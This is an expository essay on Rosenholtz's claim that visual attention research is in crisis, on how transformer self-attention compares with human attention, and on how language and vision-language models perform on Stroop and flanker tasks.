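Rosenholtz takes the idea of a scientific crisis from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn thought that scientists usually work within a paradigm, an agreed set of theories, methods and problems. A crisis begins when they find important results that the paradigm can't easily explain, and it lasts until a new paradigm emerges. In his main example, astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the solar system saw Mars move backwards at times and explained this by adding epicycles, circles that travel round other circles. Later astronomers put the sun at the centre instead.

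She finds Kuhn's main signs of a crisis in research on visual attention:

- Important results don't fit the theory. People grasp the gist of a street scene, or the average size of a group of circles, at a glance. Treisman's theory implies that they need to attend to one object after another just to combine colours with shapes.
- Standard methods no longer give the answers they promised. Researchers expected both visual search and dual tasks, in which people do two things at once, to reveal which abilities need attention, but the two methods disagree.
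- The theory grows more complicated without predicting more. To explain how people grasp the gist of a scene, researchers added a diffuse form of attention, or a separate visual pathway that doesn't select. They left it unclear what information diffuse attention provides, and whether people can use it while concentrating on one object.

Rosenholtz argues that the new kinds of attention are too vague to improve predictions. She doesn't object to new mechanisms in general, since epicycles did improve astronomers' predictions.

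### What people lose away from the point of gaze

People can easily name a letter that stands alone at the edge of vision, but they find it hard to identify when other letters are close on either side. They may report the letters in the wrong order, or see a jumble of parts from several letters. Vision scientists call this crowding. Blur can't be the whole explanation, because the letter becomes readable again when its neighbours are moved further away.

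Rosenholtz and others explain crowding as a form of data compression:

1. The visual system detects edges of different orientations and sizes across the whole image.
2. It pools the results over regions that overlap and that grow in proportion to their distance from the point of gaze.
3. For each region it keeps a large set of summary statistics, mostly about how strongly edges of one sort go with edges of another.
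4. Later stages of vision work from these summaries, so they have a good deal of information about what a region contains but much less about how its parts fit together.

Her laboratory built a computer model of this process called the Texture Tiling Model. Given an image and a point of gaze, it generates new images with the same summary statistics as the original. People should be able to see at a glance anything that is easy to make out in all of the new images, because the summaries preserve it. Details that change from one image to the next have been lost. Images generated from a photograph of a bus stop still show a street with waiting people, cars, trees and a building, though the details are scrambled. So the model explains how people get the gist of a scene without a special kind of attention for scenes.

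### Finding a T among Ls

Visual search is the clearest case of a difficulty that researchers once attributed to attention. People can find a tilted line among upright ones almost immediately. They take much longer to find a T among Ls, or a white upright bar among bars that are white or upright but not both. Treisman thought that a unique tilt stands out without attention, but that people have to attend to each letter in turn to combine its strokes.

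The summaries explain the same difference without requiring attention to each letter. A patch of upright lines has different statistics from a patch that includes one tilted line, because only the second contains a tilted edge. But a T and an L both consist of one horizontal stroke and one vertical stroke. When the researchers generated images from the summary of a patch that included a T, no clear T appeared, yet several Ts appeared in images generated from a patch of only Ls. The summaries of the two patches are therefore too similar to show which one contains the target, so people have to move their eyes closer, and a larger display gives them more places to check. The white upright bar is hard to find for the same reason, because images generated from a patch without one can contain one.

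On this account, people take in many letters at once, but in too little detail to tell a T from an L.

The model can make numerical predictions, so it is easier to test than a vague appeal to attention. In one set of ten search conditions, peripheral vision accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in difficulty. Rosenholtz adds that researchers shouldn't assume that attention accounts for the remaining 25 per cent. In another experiment, the model predicted the results for five new pairs of conditions in advance, which is better evidence than a fit made after the results are in. These findings make a strong case that peripheral vision is a major reason some searches are hard.

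Rosenholtz's model is incomplete. In *Beyond Bouma's window*, Doerig, Bornet, Rosenholtz and colleagues (2019) tested 12 models of crowding, including hers, against evidence that the overall arrangement of a display strongly affects crowding. Models with a stage that groups elements explained the data best. But her argument about search doesn't depend entirely on her model, because her laboratory also directly tested how well people tell targets from distractors in peripheral vision.

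### Why search and dual tasks disagree

In a typical dual task, people do something demanding at the point of gaze while also judging something at the edge of vision. If they judge it as well as they would without the central task, researchers conclude that the judgement needs no attention. Visual search should lead to the same conclusions, but often doesn't. For example, people find it hard to search for one kind of scene among others, which suggests that recognising scenes needs attention, even though they can recognise a single scene at the edge of vision while busy with a central task.

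Rosenholtz explains the disagreement by the amount of clutter in the displays. A search display packs many scenes together, so they crowd one another, while a dual-task display usually contains only one or two things. Combinations of colour and orientation are likewise hard to search for but easy to judge when only two items are on the screen. Clutter can also help people search, because the way cubes line up in a dense array makes it easier to find one lit from a different direction.

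If search difficulty partly reflects crowding, researchers should also interpret correlations between attention tests cautiously. Someone who is slow to find a T among Ls may have poor peripheral vision for closely spaced shapes. That could be one reason Treviño and colleagues found only a weak link between this test and the others, though they didn't test this explanation.

### Less certain reclassifications

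Rosenholtz also reconsiders three other effects, with varying success.

The most convincing case concerns cues that mark some of the items in a display as possible targets. People search faster and make fewer mistakes with these cues, perhaps because they attend to the marked items and process them better. But Palmer, Ames and Lindsey showed in 1993 that an ideal observer with unlimited capacity would improve too. If, for example, each distractor had a 5 per cent chance of looking like the target, the chance that at least one of 16 distractors would cause a false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent. A cue that reduced the candidates to four would lower that chance to about 19 per cent, even if the person saw each item exactly as well as before. Anderson's argument that probabilities can replace attention works well here, but it doesn't cover every case, because other experiments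 with similar methods do suggest a limited capacity.

Another effect is the advantage for targets on a cued object. The experimenter shows two rectangles and cues one end of one of them. People respond about 10 to 20 milliseconds faster to a target at the other end of that rectangle than to one equally far away on the other rectangle. Psychologists usually conclude that attention spreads through the cued object. Rosenholtz points out that most of these experiments didn't track people's eyes, and that the target appears at the cued place on as many as 75 to 80 per cent of trials, which gives people a reason to look there. If they do, the edges of both rectangles lie between the point they are looking at and a target on the other rectangle, and may crowd the target. The advantage is also larger for horizontal rectangles, which fits this explanation because peripheral vision is better along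 the horizontal. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that people broke the rule about keeping their eyes still, and only eye tracking can show whether they did. The same doubt applies to the experiment with invisible rectangles that changed Mole's mind.

Rosenholtz's explanation of illusory conjunctions is weaker. In 1982, Treisman and Schmidt briefly showed people coloured letters with digits on either side. People reported the digits first, then the letters. They paired a letter with the wrong colour about a third of the time, and much less often reported a colour that wasn't there. Treisman and Schmidt took the wrong pairings as support for Treisman's theory. The letters were at the point of gaze, so Rosenholtz doesn't attribute the errors to peripheral vision. She notes that the experimenters adjusted the display time for each person until mistakes about single features reached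 about 10 per cent. People would make no mistakes with longer displays and would guess with shorter ones, so at intermediate times they were bound to be partly right. But this doesn't explain why the mistakes were so often wrong pairings.

### A year without the word

Rosenholtz thought that replacing the theory would not be enough. If standard methods had measured the wrong thing, researchers also needed to check which phenomena a theory of attention should explain. She compared this to Francis Bacon's work on heat. Bacon listed hot things, and similar things that lacked heat, before deciding what heat was. But nobody can list the effects of attention while also reconsidering what attention is.

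Rosenholtz banned the word "attention" from her laboratory for a year. Members of the group also avoided "selection" or explained what they meant by it, and she encouraged them not to accept explanations that appealed to "available resources" without describing the resources. For each effect, they asked whether they would still call it attention if they had to use the word sparingly. They did not need it for shifts of gaze, because vision scientists already have words for eye movements and for planning them. Nor did they need it for the use of prior knowledge, which any reasonable model of vision includes. Anderson deleted the word from sentences to see what it contributed, whereas Rosenholtz used the ban to work out which experimental results still had to be explained by a limit on what people can do.

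Inattentional blindness is one of the effects that remained. People doing a task often miss an unexpected object in plain view, such as a person in a gorilla suit who walks through a ball game. A simpler description, without the word "attention", is that people do badly at a task they didn't know they had, and better once someone tells them about it. Rosenholtz finds this unsurprising, but a visual system with no limits would do every task at once and notice the gorilla.

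Several other limits stayed on her list:

- People often do worse at two tasks together than at either alone, even at the point of gaze.
- They can track only a few moving objects at once.
- They can't follow every line in a tangle at the same time.
- They struggle to use complicated cues about which items to consider.

She also listed successes that any theory has to explain, such as grasping the gist of a scene and avoiding obstacles without noticing them.

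### A limit on complexity

Rosenholtz once favoured the idea that inattention is like looking away, with the visual system summarising larger regions when people aren't attending to them. She gave it up partly because the theory was too vague about how large the regions become, and partly because it began to resemble another ad hoc fix. It still treated attention as a gate that lets only some information through for further processing.

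Rosenholtz's preferred theory has no gate. It holds that people always perceive by doing some task, though they may not be aware of which one, and that there is a limit on how complex that task can be. Each image can be treated as a point in a space whose axes are the visual system's measurements, and a task is complex if it needs a complicated boundary to separate one group of points from another. The points for chairs lie far from the points for rabbits, so a flat boundary can separate them. The points for coffee tables and dining tables overlap, so people make mistakes, but the best boundary may still be simple. Other groups don't overlap, but only a winding boundary can separate them.

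This would explain why people perform worse when they do two tasks at once. If each task has two possible answers, doing both means distinguishing four combinations, which usually takes a more complicated boundary. The limit can't simply be on the number of tasks, because some pairs are easy to combine. It can't be on difficulty in general either, because some pairs still interfere more than others when experimenters adjust display times to make the single tasks equally hard.

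She admits she can only speculate about what sets the limit. It might be the number of neurons involved, the curvature of the boundary, or the number of flat pieces needed to approximate the boundary. Without a definite measure of complexity, someone could call a task complex whenever people did it badly, which is the same circularity that critics found in "attention".

### The symposium and the commentaries

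Before the article's formal publication, Rosenholtz presented her case at a Vision Sciences Society symposium in May 2024, *Attention: accept, reject, or major revisions?* The programme grouped her with Anderson as speakers who thought scientists may be better off without the concept of attention. Wu, Shomstein and the organiser, Alon Zivony, wanted to keep it with changes. Zivony blamed much of the confusion on the assumption that selection happens at a single moment, which divides processing before attention from processing after it. He described attention instead as a process that adjusts perception as it unfolds. Rosenholtz's article is milder than the programme suggests. She says one could use "attention" to mean choosing and doing a task, though all perception would then require it.

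Many commentators deny that there is a crisis. Árni Kristjánsson and Andrey Chetverikov, in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously*, defend their loose concept of attention by pointing to progress in understanding how the brain prioritises and gathers information. Posner (2025), in *Building attention on a firm foundation*, thinks the field's empirical foundation can accommodate the findings about search. Poth and Poth (2025), in *Spurious crisis versus sustainable science*, warn that a paradigm change would disrupt the gradual accumulation of results.

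Denison (2025), in *Is attention a theory?*, questions the comparison with Kuhn's astronomers. She argues that attention is a concept like memory or emotion, which covers many phenomena and needs several explanations, rather than a theory. If so, a theory of visual search can fail without putting attention in crisis. This is the best reply to Rosenholtz's use of Kuhn, but it offers little support for the view that attention is a natural kind.

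Chapman, Addleman and Störmer (2025) argue in *In defense of attention* that Rosenholtz's appeal to tasks and decision boundaries can't account for attention's effects on perception itself. For example, a patch can look slightly higher in contrast when people attend to it. Rosenholtz had already acknowledged that such changes fit her theory badly. She suggested that people might be imagining the marked place while they keep track of it, which would explain why the changes are small, but she offered no test of this.

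Dux, Dell'Acqua and Wyble (2025), in *(Temporal) Visual Attention NOT in Crisis*, point to the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of letters or pictures often miss a target that comes shortly after another target. They do better if they can ignore the earlier one. Peripheral vision can't explain that difference, because the images and their position are the same in both cases. Rosenholtz agrees that this is clear evidence of a mechanism like attention, and thinks it probably belongs on her list.

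Wolfe (2025), in *Attention and visual search*, accepts that researchers have used the word too freely, but insists that any plausible model of search must include selective attention. Rosenholtz agrees that search can run into limits on tasks, but says she doesn't know what he means by "selective attention". Part of their disagreement is about the word. Even on her account of search for a T among Ls, people have to choose where to look next, and she classes this as eye movements, whereas Wu would call it attention. Wolfe and Rosenholtz could still test whether people also inspect letters one at a time between eye movements. Vanunu and Ratcliff (2025), in *The interplay between selective attention and summary statistics*, argue that summarising and selecting depend on each other, citing biases in how people estimate the number or average size of things. Rosenholtz answers that estimating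 an average is a task, while her model concerns the information available for any task.

Some commentators think that many constraints on perception and action combine to determine what people respond to, and that "attention" is a name for the result. Rosenholtz finds versions of this view in the commentaries by Dudarev and Enns and by Morsella and colleagues. Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, would ban the word "attention" for mechanisms but not for the phenomena they explain.

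O'Bryan and Song (2025) and Prasad and Hommel (2025) agree with Rosenholtz that there is a crisis but think she defines it too narrowly. In *Visual attention as an integrated sensorimotor process*, O'Bryan and Song blame part of it on studying attention mainly as perception, and want to study vision and action as one system. In *Crisis, contextualized*, Prasad and Hommel say her solutions aren't bold enough, because the problem extends beyond attention to the way psychologists divide up the mind.

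### Did anyone answer the signs of a crisis?

Rosenholtz replies in *Toward a paradigm shift in visual attention* (2025) that many commentators questioned whether there was a crisis but "none countered the listed signs". She argues that progress doesn't rule out a crisis, since astronomers who put the earth at the centre also made useful measurements, and that changing paradigms doesn't mean forgetting earlier results.

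Her claim fairly describes how the commentators treated Treisman's theory. By her account, hardly any of them defended it, and several said it had been in trouble for a long time. But this also weakens her case, because the signs of crisis are mostly evidence that this one theory has failed. If most researchers had already stopped relying on it, its failure is a poor reason to say the whole field is in crisis. She answers that researchers still rely on the theory's assumptions, for instance when they take for granted that some processing is automatic. That may well be true, but it calls only for correcting particular assumptions.

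Denison's commentary also addresses the sign about complexity, at least indirectly. Having more kinds of attention is a problem only if researchers expected a single theory to cover them. Rosenholtz does expect one, and argues that a unifying theory can be useful even if different brain areas carry out the tasks it covers. For example, vision scientists can predict how well people detect circles and checkerboards from how well they detect simpler patterns, without supposing that the brain has a separate mechanism for each.

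She thinks the distinction between exogenous and endogenous attention may be partly an artefact of this kind. An arrow works more slowly than a flash because people have to interpret it. If one arrow pointed to another arrow, the delay would be longer still, but nobody would infer a third kind of attention. This is a good argument against relying on timing alone, but it is less effective against the magnetic stimulation experiments, in which pulses to the same area affected the two kinds of attention differently.

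### What might remain

Removing visual search from the effects credited to attention doesn't show whether the remaining effects share a mechanism. Similarly, when doctors learned that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, they stopped blaming ulcers mainly on stress, but this didn't reveal whether the illnesses that stress does cause have a common mechanism. Removing visual search also affects only vision. Crowding between letters can't explain how people follow one voice at a party or stay alert on a night shift, and Rosenholtz says she kept to vision because it is what she knows.

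Within vision, Rosenholtz's theory would gain strong support if one measure of complexity predicted several of the remaining limits. Researchers could estimate the complexity limit from dual tasks and use it to predict how many moving objects people can track and how often they miss an unexpected one. Rosenholtz proposes a simpler first step, checking whether, in a trained neural network's internal representation, pairs of tasks that people find hard to combine need more complex boundaries than easy pairs. People would have to try equally hard at both, as two commentators pointed out. If one measure did predict several limits, visual attention would cover fewer effects than before but would be a much better candidate for a natural kind, because findings about one limit would carry over to the others.

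If the same limit also predicted how many digits people can remember and how many steps of an argument they can follow, it would be a limit on thinking in general, with nothing distinctive to attention. Rosenholtz suspects that the limit extends beyond vision, and she has related it to working memory. Her theory also implies that choosing a task is part of all perception, so calling that choice "attention" would no longer distinguish some cases of seeing from others.

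The evidence so far fits neither outcome very well. The attentional blink depends on the time between two targets, and cues change how things look even when the task is simple, so a limit on complexity would need extra assumptions to explain either effect. If such a limit predicted how much performance drops when people do two tasks at once, but not these two effects, visual attention would cover fewer effects than before and still be more than one thing.

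## What attention means in language models, and how models do on attention tests

Engineers use "attention" for an operation inside neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers to fit examples. Language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, depend on this operation. Some researchers ask how closely it resembles human attention, while others ask how whole models perform on the tasks psychologists give people. These are different questions, because a model's behaviour also depends on its other parts, its training and the wording of its instructions.

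### A way round a bottleneck

Computer vision researchers have used the word "attention" since the mid-1970s, but its meaning in language models comes from a translation program described in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014). The program was meant to fix a weakness in earlier ones, which used one network to compress the source sentence into a single list of numbers and a second network to write the translation from that list. The list had the same length however long the sentence was, and long sentences were translated badly.

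The new program kept a separate list for each source word. Before writing each word of the translation, it gave every source word a weight and combined the lists in proportion. When it translated "the man" as "l'homme", it could use both English words to choose the French article, which depends on the noun. On a standard English-to-French test, it scored 26.8 for agreement with human translations, against 17.8 for the older design, and its score did not drop on sentences of 50 words or more. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the weighting "implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder", the network that writes the translation.

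Broadbent and many later psychologists thought that people need attention because the mind has a bottleneck, whereas Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to their model to remove a bottleneck.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Earlier networks read a text one word at a time and used attention as an addition, while the transformer relies on attention alone to relate the words to one another. It mostly uses self-attention, in which the words being weighted come from the same text as the word being processed.

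### From scores to weights

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one, called its representation. Each layer of the network updates all the representations. Self-attention does part of this work in four steps:

1. The model multiplies each token's representation by three sets of numbers learned in training. The results are three new lists: a query, a key and a value.
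2. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the key of every visible token. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the products and divides by a constant. The result is a score.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, using a function called softmax.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

The softmax formula is:

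weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens

Suppose a text begins "Anna lost her keys" and the model is updating "her". When Vaswani and colleagues' transformer generates text, it blocks attention to later tokens, so "keys" can't affect this update. The scores and values below are invented, and each value is a single number to keep the arithmetic short.

| Visible token | Score | e^(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
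|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.7 |
| lost | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| her | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 20 | 1.8 |

The weighted sum is about 8.5, and the model adds it to the old representation of "her". "Lost" gets about a quarter of the weight but adds nothing to the sum because its value is 0. So the weights alone don't show how much each token affected the result.

The tokens also compete for weight. If the score for "her" rose from 0 to 2, the weight of "Anna" would fall from 0.67 to 0.42, even though its own score stayed the same. This resembles normalization in the visual cortex, where a neuron's response can fall because other neurons in its pool become more active.

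Every visible token normally gets some weight, because e^(score) is always above zero, though the weight is sometimes too small to matter. To exclude a token completely, the model sets its score to minus infinity, as it does with "keys". The constant in the second step keeps the scores from growing so large that almost all the weight goes to one token, which would make training difficult.

Vaswani and colleagues' transformer runs eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Each head has its own learned numbers, so it produces its own weights. The part of the network that processes the source text has six layers, so it computes 4,800 sets of weights for a text of 100 tokens.

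### Selection, capacity, goals and action

Selecting by degrees doesn't sharply distinguish self-attention from human attention, since neurons in the visual cortex also respond to things a monkey is ignoring, just less strongly. A bigger difference is the number of selections made at once. In the cueing task, a person attends to the left or to the right. In a transformer, one head may give most of its weight to a noun while another gives most of its weight to a comma, and Vaswani and colleagues report that individual heads clearly learn different tasks. There is often no single thing the whole model is "attending to" at a given moment.

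Psychologists who want to keep the concept of attention often stress its limited capacity. Ma, Kim and colleagues (2025), for example, describe it as a resource-limited process in *Attention is still a productive framework*. The weights in self-attention always sum to 1, like a fixed budget, but this doesn't limit how many tokens the model can process, because each layer updates them all in parallel. A head may still be limited in how much information it can pass on accurately. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, argue that such limits explain why language models struggle with problems that require combining information from many parts of a text, such as working out whether a chain of links connects two points in a network. This capacity limit concerns communication between tokens, and it might have quite different causes from a limit on how many things a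 person can track at once.

Self-attention also has no separate control signal for goals. The attention scores depend only on the tokens' current representations and on parameters fixed in training. But instructions to a language model are part of its input, so "name the ink, not the word" can change the queries and keys of the tokens that follow. A goal then influences the attention weights in the same way as any other input. In monkeys and people, by contrast, frontal areas of the brain help to direct attention.

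Bahdanau and colleagues' original mechanism comes closest to guiding action, because it computed each set of weights to produce the next word. In a transformer, most sets of weights only prepare representations for later layers. They eventually affect the output, but so does almost everything else in the network.

### The argument that self-attention is grouping

A vision transformer applies the same design to images, cutting each one into small squares and treating each square as a token. Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, argue that self-attention resembles the human ability to see similar things as belonging together, rather than human attention. On their analysis, a token gives the most weight to tokens like itself, and the weighted sum then makes the similar tokens even more alike. They compare this to relaxation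 labelling, an older computer vision technique that repeatedly adjusts the interpretation of each part of an image to fit its neighbours, with each transformer layer performing one round.

Their other argument is that human visual attention depends partly on feedback, signals that carry information about goals from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Information in a vision transformer flows only forwards, so it could at most implement the kind of attention that a conspicuous stimulus attracts.

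Mehrani and Tsotsos ran two tests on five families of vision transformer. For the first, they made 1,800 images of shapes in four rows, with alternate rows differing in one feature, such as hue or size. In nearly every layer, the self-attention modules produced different outputs for the two sets of shapes, which the researchers took as evidence of grouping. This evidence is weak, because any module whose output depends on hue would respond differently to red and blue shapes, whether or not it grouped them.

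The second test used images in which one item stood out from the rest, such as an odd shape in a grid of 49. The researchers averaged the output of each self-attention module into a map and checked whether the highest points fell on the odd item. Generally, the modules gave higher values to the other items or to the background. This is better evidence that self-attention doesn't single out conspicuous things in a picture. But the models were trained on ordinary photographs and weren't instructed to look for an odd item, and averaging could have hidden a signal present in only part of a module's output.

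The claim that tokens favour similar tokens also needs qualifying. A model computes queries and keys with different sets of learned numbers, so a token's query can match the key of a different token, as the query of "her" might match the key of "Anna". In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) found that the early layers of many vision transformers, especially those trained to classify images, favoured similar tokens. They point out that a token can also benefit from giving weight to dissimilar tokens, which supply context. So Mehrani and Tsotsos's description seems to fit some layers better than others.

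Other researchers accept the link with grouping and build on it. *Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) describes a vision model made entirely of grouping operations, and its analysis suggests that self-attention could emerge in training as a special case of grouping. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) uses the matches between image patches in a vision transformer to model how people group the parts of an object. The patches that most strongly match a given patch usually belong to the same object as that patch. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) continues research on this resemblance.

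Many psychologists think attention helps people group the parts of an object, so an operation that groups could be part of attention, and "grouping, not attention" is too simple a choice. The feedback argument also applies less well to language models, because they can receive instructions and they add each token they write to the text they process next, so their earlier outputs influence their later processing.

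### Naming the ink of mismatched words

Most tests of whole models use conflict tasks, which psychologists associate with executive attention. The most common is the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), people in the original 1935 experiment took 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 colour words printed in mismatched ink, and 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares. The ink colour did not affect how fast they read the words. Children who can't yet read show little interference, so the interference seems to arise because reading has become automatic.

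The conflict affects adults mostly by slowing their answers. A language model that answers immediately can't slow down, because it puts every item through the same number of layers. Any effect of the conflict therefore has to appear as errors or as less confidence in the right answer.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, wrote ten colour words in each of ten ink colours, which gave 10 matching images and 90 mismatched ones. They first tested CLIP and SigLIP-2, which score how well a caption fits an image rather than writing answers. Given ten captions of the form "The text is written in red color", CLIP chose the right ink for about 20 per cent of the mismatched images and SigLIP-2 for 5 to 6 per cent. When the captions were about the word instead, CLIP was right 97.8 per cent of the time and SigLIP-2 100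 per cent.

In a control test, scrambled letters replaced the colour words in the same ink, and CLIP chose the right ink about 78 per cent of the time. This suggests that the meaning of the words, and not just an inability to see the ink, caused most of its errors with the colour words.

Teker's group then gave the images to six models that can write answers. When asked "What color is the word in this image?", Kosmos-2 never named the ink of a mismatched word, InstructBLIP named only the ink 28.9 per cent of the time, and LLaVA did so 54.4 per cent of the time. BLIP-2 often mentioned both the word and the ink, which is a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question. Qwen2-VL's results are more informative because its instructions were explicit. It named the ink correctly for 60 per cent of mismatched words when the researchers asked for the ink colour, but for only 31.1 per cent when they also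 told it to ignore the written word. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have made it more influential. With nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24 to 97 per cent.

These were fairly small models from 2024 or earlier. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) reports a similar test with three newer ones, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4b. Its image set uses 59 colour names, such as "denim" and "verdigris", and all three models scored below 12 per cent when naming patches of these colours without text. With 11 basic colours, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 named 91 to 100 per cent correctly. Poor colour vocabulary can therefore look like interference unless researchers test the two separately. Some interference remained even with the most effective remedy tested, and Qwen3-VL still made Stroop errors on 4 per cent of the easy items and 12.5 per cent of the hard ones.

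### Lists of forty words

The largest failures come from longer lists. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, a preprint later published in *PNAS Nexus*, that leading models failed the Stroop task as lists grew longer. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, a news release on EurekAlert!, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly named 91 per cent of mismatched colours in lists of 5 words, 57 per cent in lists of 10 and 15 per cent in lists of 40. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24 per cent at 40. In lists that mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped to nearly zero.

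According to the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, the models still read the words almost perfectly and named colours very accurately when they matched the words. Because they read so well, they probably did not simply lose their place in the list. Their nearly zero scores on mixed lists also suggest that they were reading the words instead of naming the colours, since random guesses would sometimes have been right.

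The success with matching words is less informative, since a model can name the colour of a red "RED" just by reading the word. To show that the conflict itself causes the collapse, researchers need to know how well the same models name the colours of 40 patches or meaningless letter strings. If the models do badly on those too, part of the problem is that they can't see colours reliably in a crowded image.

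Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers fail to increase their control as interference rises. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) seems to contradict this. People usually handle a mismatched word better when the previous word was also mismatched, which psychologists attribute to the first conflict recruiting more control. Hu tested 13 vision-language models on sequences of Stroop trials, and 12 showed the same pattern. The other may have been too accurate to show any improvement.

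The two results may not conflict, because Hu's models dealt with separate trials and Patel's with one crowded list. Hu's models could also have improved simply because an earlier mismatched trial made the instructions clearer, without any general increase in control. If that trial stays in the model's input, its correct answer shows that the task is to name the ink, whereas a trial with a matching word leaves the task ambiguous.

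### Conflict in plain text

Researchers can also test language models that don't process images by describing the stimulus in words. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), for example, a model reads that the word "RED" is printed in a certain colour of ink and has to report the ink colour. This changes the task, because people in the original version read the word automatically while trying to name the colour, whereas the model gets both as text and has to choose the right one.

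Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 openly available models and compared the results with published human data. On the Stroop task, the models' average accuracy fell from 92.6 per cent on matching items to 55.5 per cent on mismatched ones, while people's fell from 97.6 to 92.5 per cent. Models answered with the written word on 37.6 per cent of mismatched items, and people did so on 4.2 per cent. But people did not take the text versions, so the differences could come partly from the change of format.

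The researchers also used the flanker task, the test with misleading arrows from the Attention Network Test. Conflicting arrows raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points and people's by 5.9, and the difference was not reliable. However, only 18 of the 54 models did reliably better than chance when all the arrows pointed the same way, and conflicting arrows can't add many errors if a model is already guessing. Among the 18 that beat chance, the increase in errors was about 32 points greater than in people.

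de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, used letters. The models had to give one answer if the middle letter was X or C and another if it was B or V, so "XXCXX" is easy and "BBCBB" creates a conflict. Six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families saw 32 strings with 30 different wordings of the prompt, 960 items in all. They were nearly perfect without conflict and about 40 to 60 per cent correct with it, while people usually score 93 to 96 per cent. Even when the models answered a conflicting item correctly, they assigned a lower probability to the right answer, which is perhaps the closest match to the human slowdown.

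Accuracy of 40 to 60 per cent is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. If the surrounding letters had fully determined the answers, accuracy would have been near zero. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trouble with the idea of the centre of a string. If so, the test measured counting as much as the ability to ignore distractors.

### Cues, search and groups of tasks

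The cueing task is much harder to adapt, because it depends on the time between a cue and a target. Hou and colleagues included written cues in their flanker task but no timing or deadline. A model receives the cue and the arrows in one prompt and answers only after processing both, so the cue can't direct it to a location before the arrows appear. This version has no equivalent of the reaction-time advantage that psychologists measure.

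The closest test to visual search is Mehrani and Tsotsos's odd-item task, which measured the output of particular modules, not whether a whole model could find and report the target.

Hou and colleagues also checked whether models' scores on related tests are correlated, as psychologists have done with people. They had sorted the 13 tasks into five groups, including cognitive control, which contained the Stroop task, the flanker task and a test of holding back a response. Once a model's overall performance was known, its scores on the other tasks in a group did not reliably help predict its score on the remaining one. About 15 per cent of random groupings predicted scores at least as well as these groups. The main dimension in the scores was closely related to model size. For these models, there is no good evidence of a common ability behind the tasks labelled "control", though the test was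 not sensitive enough to rule out a weak one.

### Newer models and familiar tests

Models seem to fail less when they are larger or use more computation. In the nine largest models that Hou and colleagues analysed separately, Stroop interference was only 4 percentage points greater than in people, and the difference was not reliable. *Logical subspace in LLMs* reports perfect scores for both of its models on a text version of another interference task. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes improvement to more computation. It uses harder tasks with two conflicts at once, so that models don't all get the maximum score, and tests less familiar conflicts, such as the word "CIRCLE" drawn in the shape of a heart. De Langis and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, to match the time pressure on people.

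Long lists are the main exception. According to EurekAlert!, Patel and colleagues found similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which were leading models in 2025 but are not the newest. Whether the collapse persists in the leading models of 2026 is an open question, and the improvement on short items does not reliably predict the answer.

Models could also score well because they are familiar with the test. The Stroop task is one of the best-known experiments in psychology, and its materials and explanations are widely available online. Hou and colleagues note that their models may have seen the published materials in training, but they didn't test for this. Recognising the test isn't always enough to pass it, though. When Patel's group gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words in mismatched colours without instructions, it identified the Stroop task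 and listed the words and colours, but got only seven of the ten right.

A model may also have learned to handle this particular kind of conflict without becoming better at ignoring distractions in general. Testing it with new combinations of features, such as the heart-shaped "CIRCLE", would help show which has happened. So would asking it to follow one of two voices or one of two interleaved texts, since practice at naming ink colors couldn't explain success on those tasks.

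### From a failed test to the mechanism

Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer's attention mechanism, which they think needs something like human executive control. But their results describe the behaviour of whole models, and other findings suggest that self-attention is at most part of the explanation. Qwen2-VL's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the question. Its worst and best scores came from the same trained network, so self-attention itself doesn't prevent a model from naming the ink colour.

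Teker and colleagues looked for the cause in CLIP's numerical representation of images. Changing the word in an image altered this representation more than changing the ink colour did. Adjusting the representation in the direction associated with a word reliably shifted CLIP's choices, but adjustments for colour had much less effect. This suggests that the word has an advantage over the colour in the finished representation, whatever the attention weights were. Training may have produced that advantage, since models, like people, get much more practice at reading than at naming colours.

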